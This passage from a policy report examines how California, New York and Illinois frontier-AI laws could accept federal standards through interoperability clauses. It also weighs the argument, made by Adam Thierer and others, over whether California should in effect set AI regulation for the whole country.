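None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so a bill that overrides state laws will generally need their support. A bill that keeps stronger state laws would still need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. This division makes the state laws more likely to remain in force for some time.

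### State laws that accept a federal standard

The three state laws already cover the case where the federal government adopts similar rules. Each lets a state agency recognise a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is at least roughly as strict as the state's own requirement. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* describes how this would work. A developer declares that it will follow the federal standard, and the state then treats it as complying with the matching state duty. If the developer breaks the federal standard, it also breaks state law.

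In California and New York, the clause covers only reporting of critical safety incidents. In Illinois, it also covers frameworks and audits. So if Congress adopted a strict reporting rule, California could accept reports made under it but would still require the company to publish a framework under SB 53.

Suppose a federal agency issues voluntary guidance asking developers to report serious incidents to it within 72 hours. A company that ignores the guidance faces no federal penalty. But if California recognises the guidance and OpenAI chooses to follow it, the clause would make a late report a violation of Californian law, which the state can enforce.

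The clause could also make part of SB 53 largely unused without repealing it. The federal standard does not have to require a report to California. If every developer chose to report only to the federal government, California's reporting system would have little use, although the state could still sue a company that failed to report. California would lose direct access to the information in exchange for a rule that covers the country more effectively.

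Each state's officials decide whether a federal standard is good enough, and states may disagree. California might accept a 15-day federal deadline that New York rejects because its own is 72 hours. Developers would then have to keep following New York's rule.

Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make a court less likely to find implied preemption, in which a federal law displaces a state law without expressly saying so. A company has more trouble arguing that state and federal rules conflict if the state lets it satisfy both by following the federal rules. The clauses would not protect SB 53 if Congress expressly overrode it.

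### Whether California should make rules for everyone

Eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, Adam Thierer, a researcher at the free-market R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation" (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). The democratic objection to one state setting national policy is that people in Ohio cannot vote for California's legislators or remove them if a law turns out badly.

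People often defend state regulation by calling the states laboratories, where one can try a policy while the others watch. Thierer argues that this defense fails if companies follow the strictest state's law everywhere, because a state that wants lighter regulation can't try it and nobody can compare the results. He also thinks federal officials are better placed to regulate frontier models because they have more technical expertise and access to classified intelligence.

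Frankenreiter's cost argument strengthens this objection, because a company that follows one rule everywhere to save money may spread a standard that most Americans would reject. California's furniture standard is the clearest example.

One reply is that Congress can overrule California whenever it wants to. California has 52 of the 435 seats in the House and two of the 100 in the Senate, so the other states have more than enough votes. Gorsuch similarly noted in the pork case that Congress had the power to set a national rule and had not used it. But Congress often fails to act even when many members dislike the existing situation, so its inaction is weak evidence that the country approves of California's rule. Carson instead sees this gridlock as a reason people need state legislatures that can act when Congress doesn't.

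Another reply is that companies choose to do business in California and can leave if they dislike its laws. This is a reasonable answer to a company, although leaving would be expensive, but a weak one to someone in Ohio, who made no such choice. It also fits SB 53 less well than most Californian laws, because a company that withdrew a model from the state's market would still have duties under SB 53 if it kept an office there.

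The best reply is that disclosure leaves other states free to make their own policy. If California requires a developer to publish a framework, Ohio can still require an audit, protect companies from lawsuits or do nothing, and its legislators have more information when they decide. By contrast, a California rule that changed a model's design could leave Ohio without the version it preferred.

This reply does not cover all of SB 53, because developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the promises in them usually apply nationwide. But the companies write those promises themselves. Thierer himself suggested that Congress could adopt new transparency requirements while overriding the states, so his main objection to SB 53 is that a state, rather than Congress, imposes them.

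The effects of a state's AI policy are also hard to keep within its borders, whether the state regulates developers or leaves them alone. If Ohio let developers take greater risks and one of their models helped someone release a virus, people in California, who have no vote in Ohio, could die. Thierer's answer would be a federal rule, and the danger is a good reason to have one. Until Congress passes it, however, a state that does nothing can also affect people in other states.

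California has accepted part of Thierer's reasoning. SB 53 prevents the state's cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so San Francisco, for example, can't impose stricter ones on OpenAI than the state does.

The objection would become stronger if California adopted the recommendations that Newsom's advisers made in November 2026, because other states could no longer ignore California's policy. Baseline safety standards could change the models that people in every state use, and an emergency shutdown order could make a model unavailable to them.
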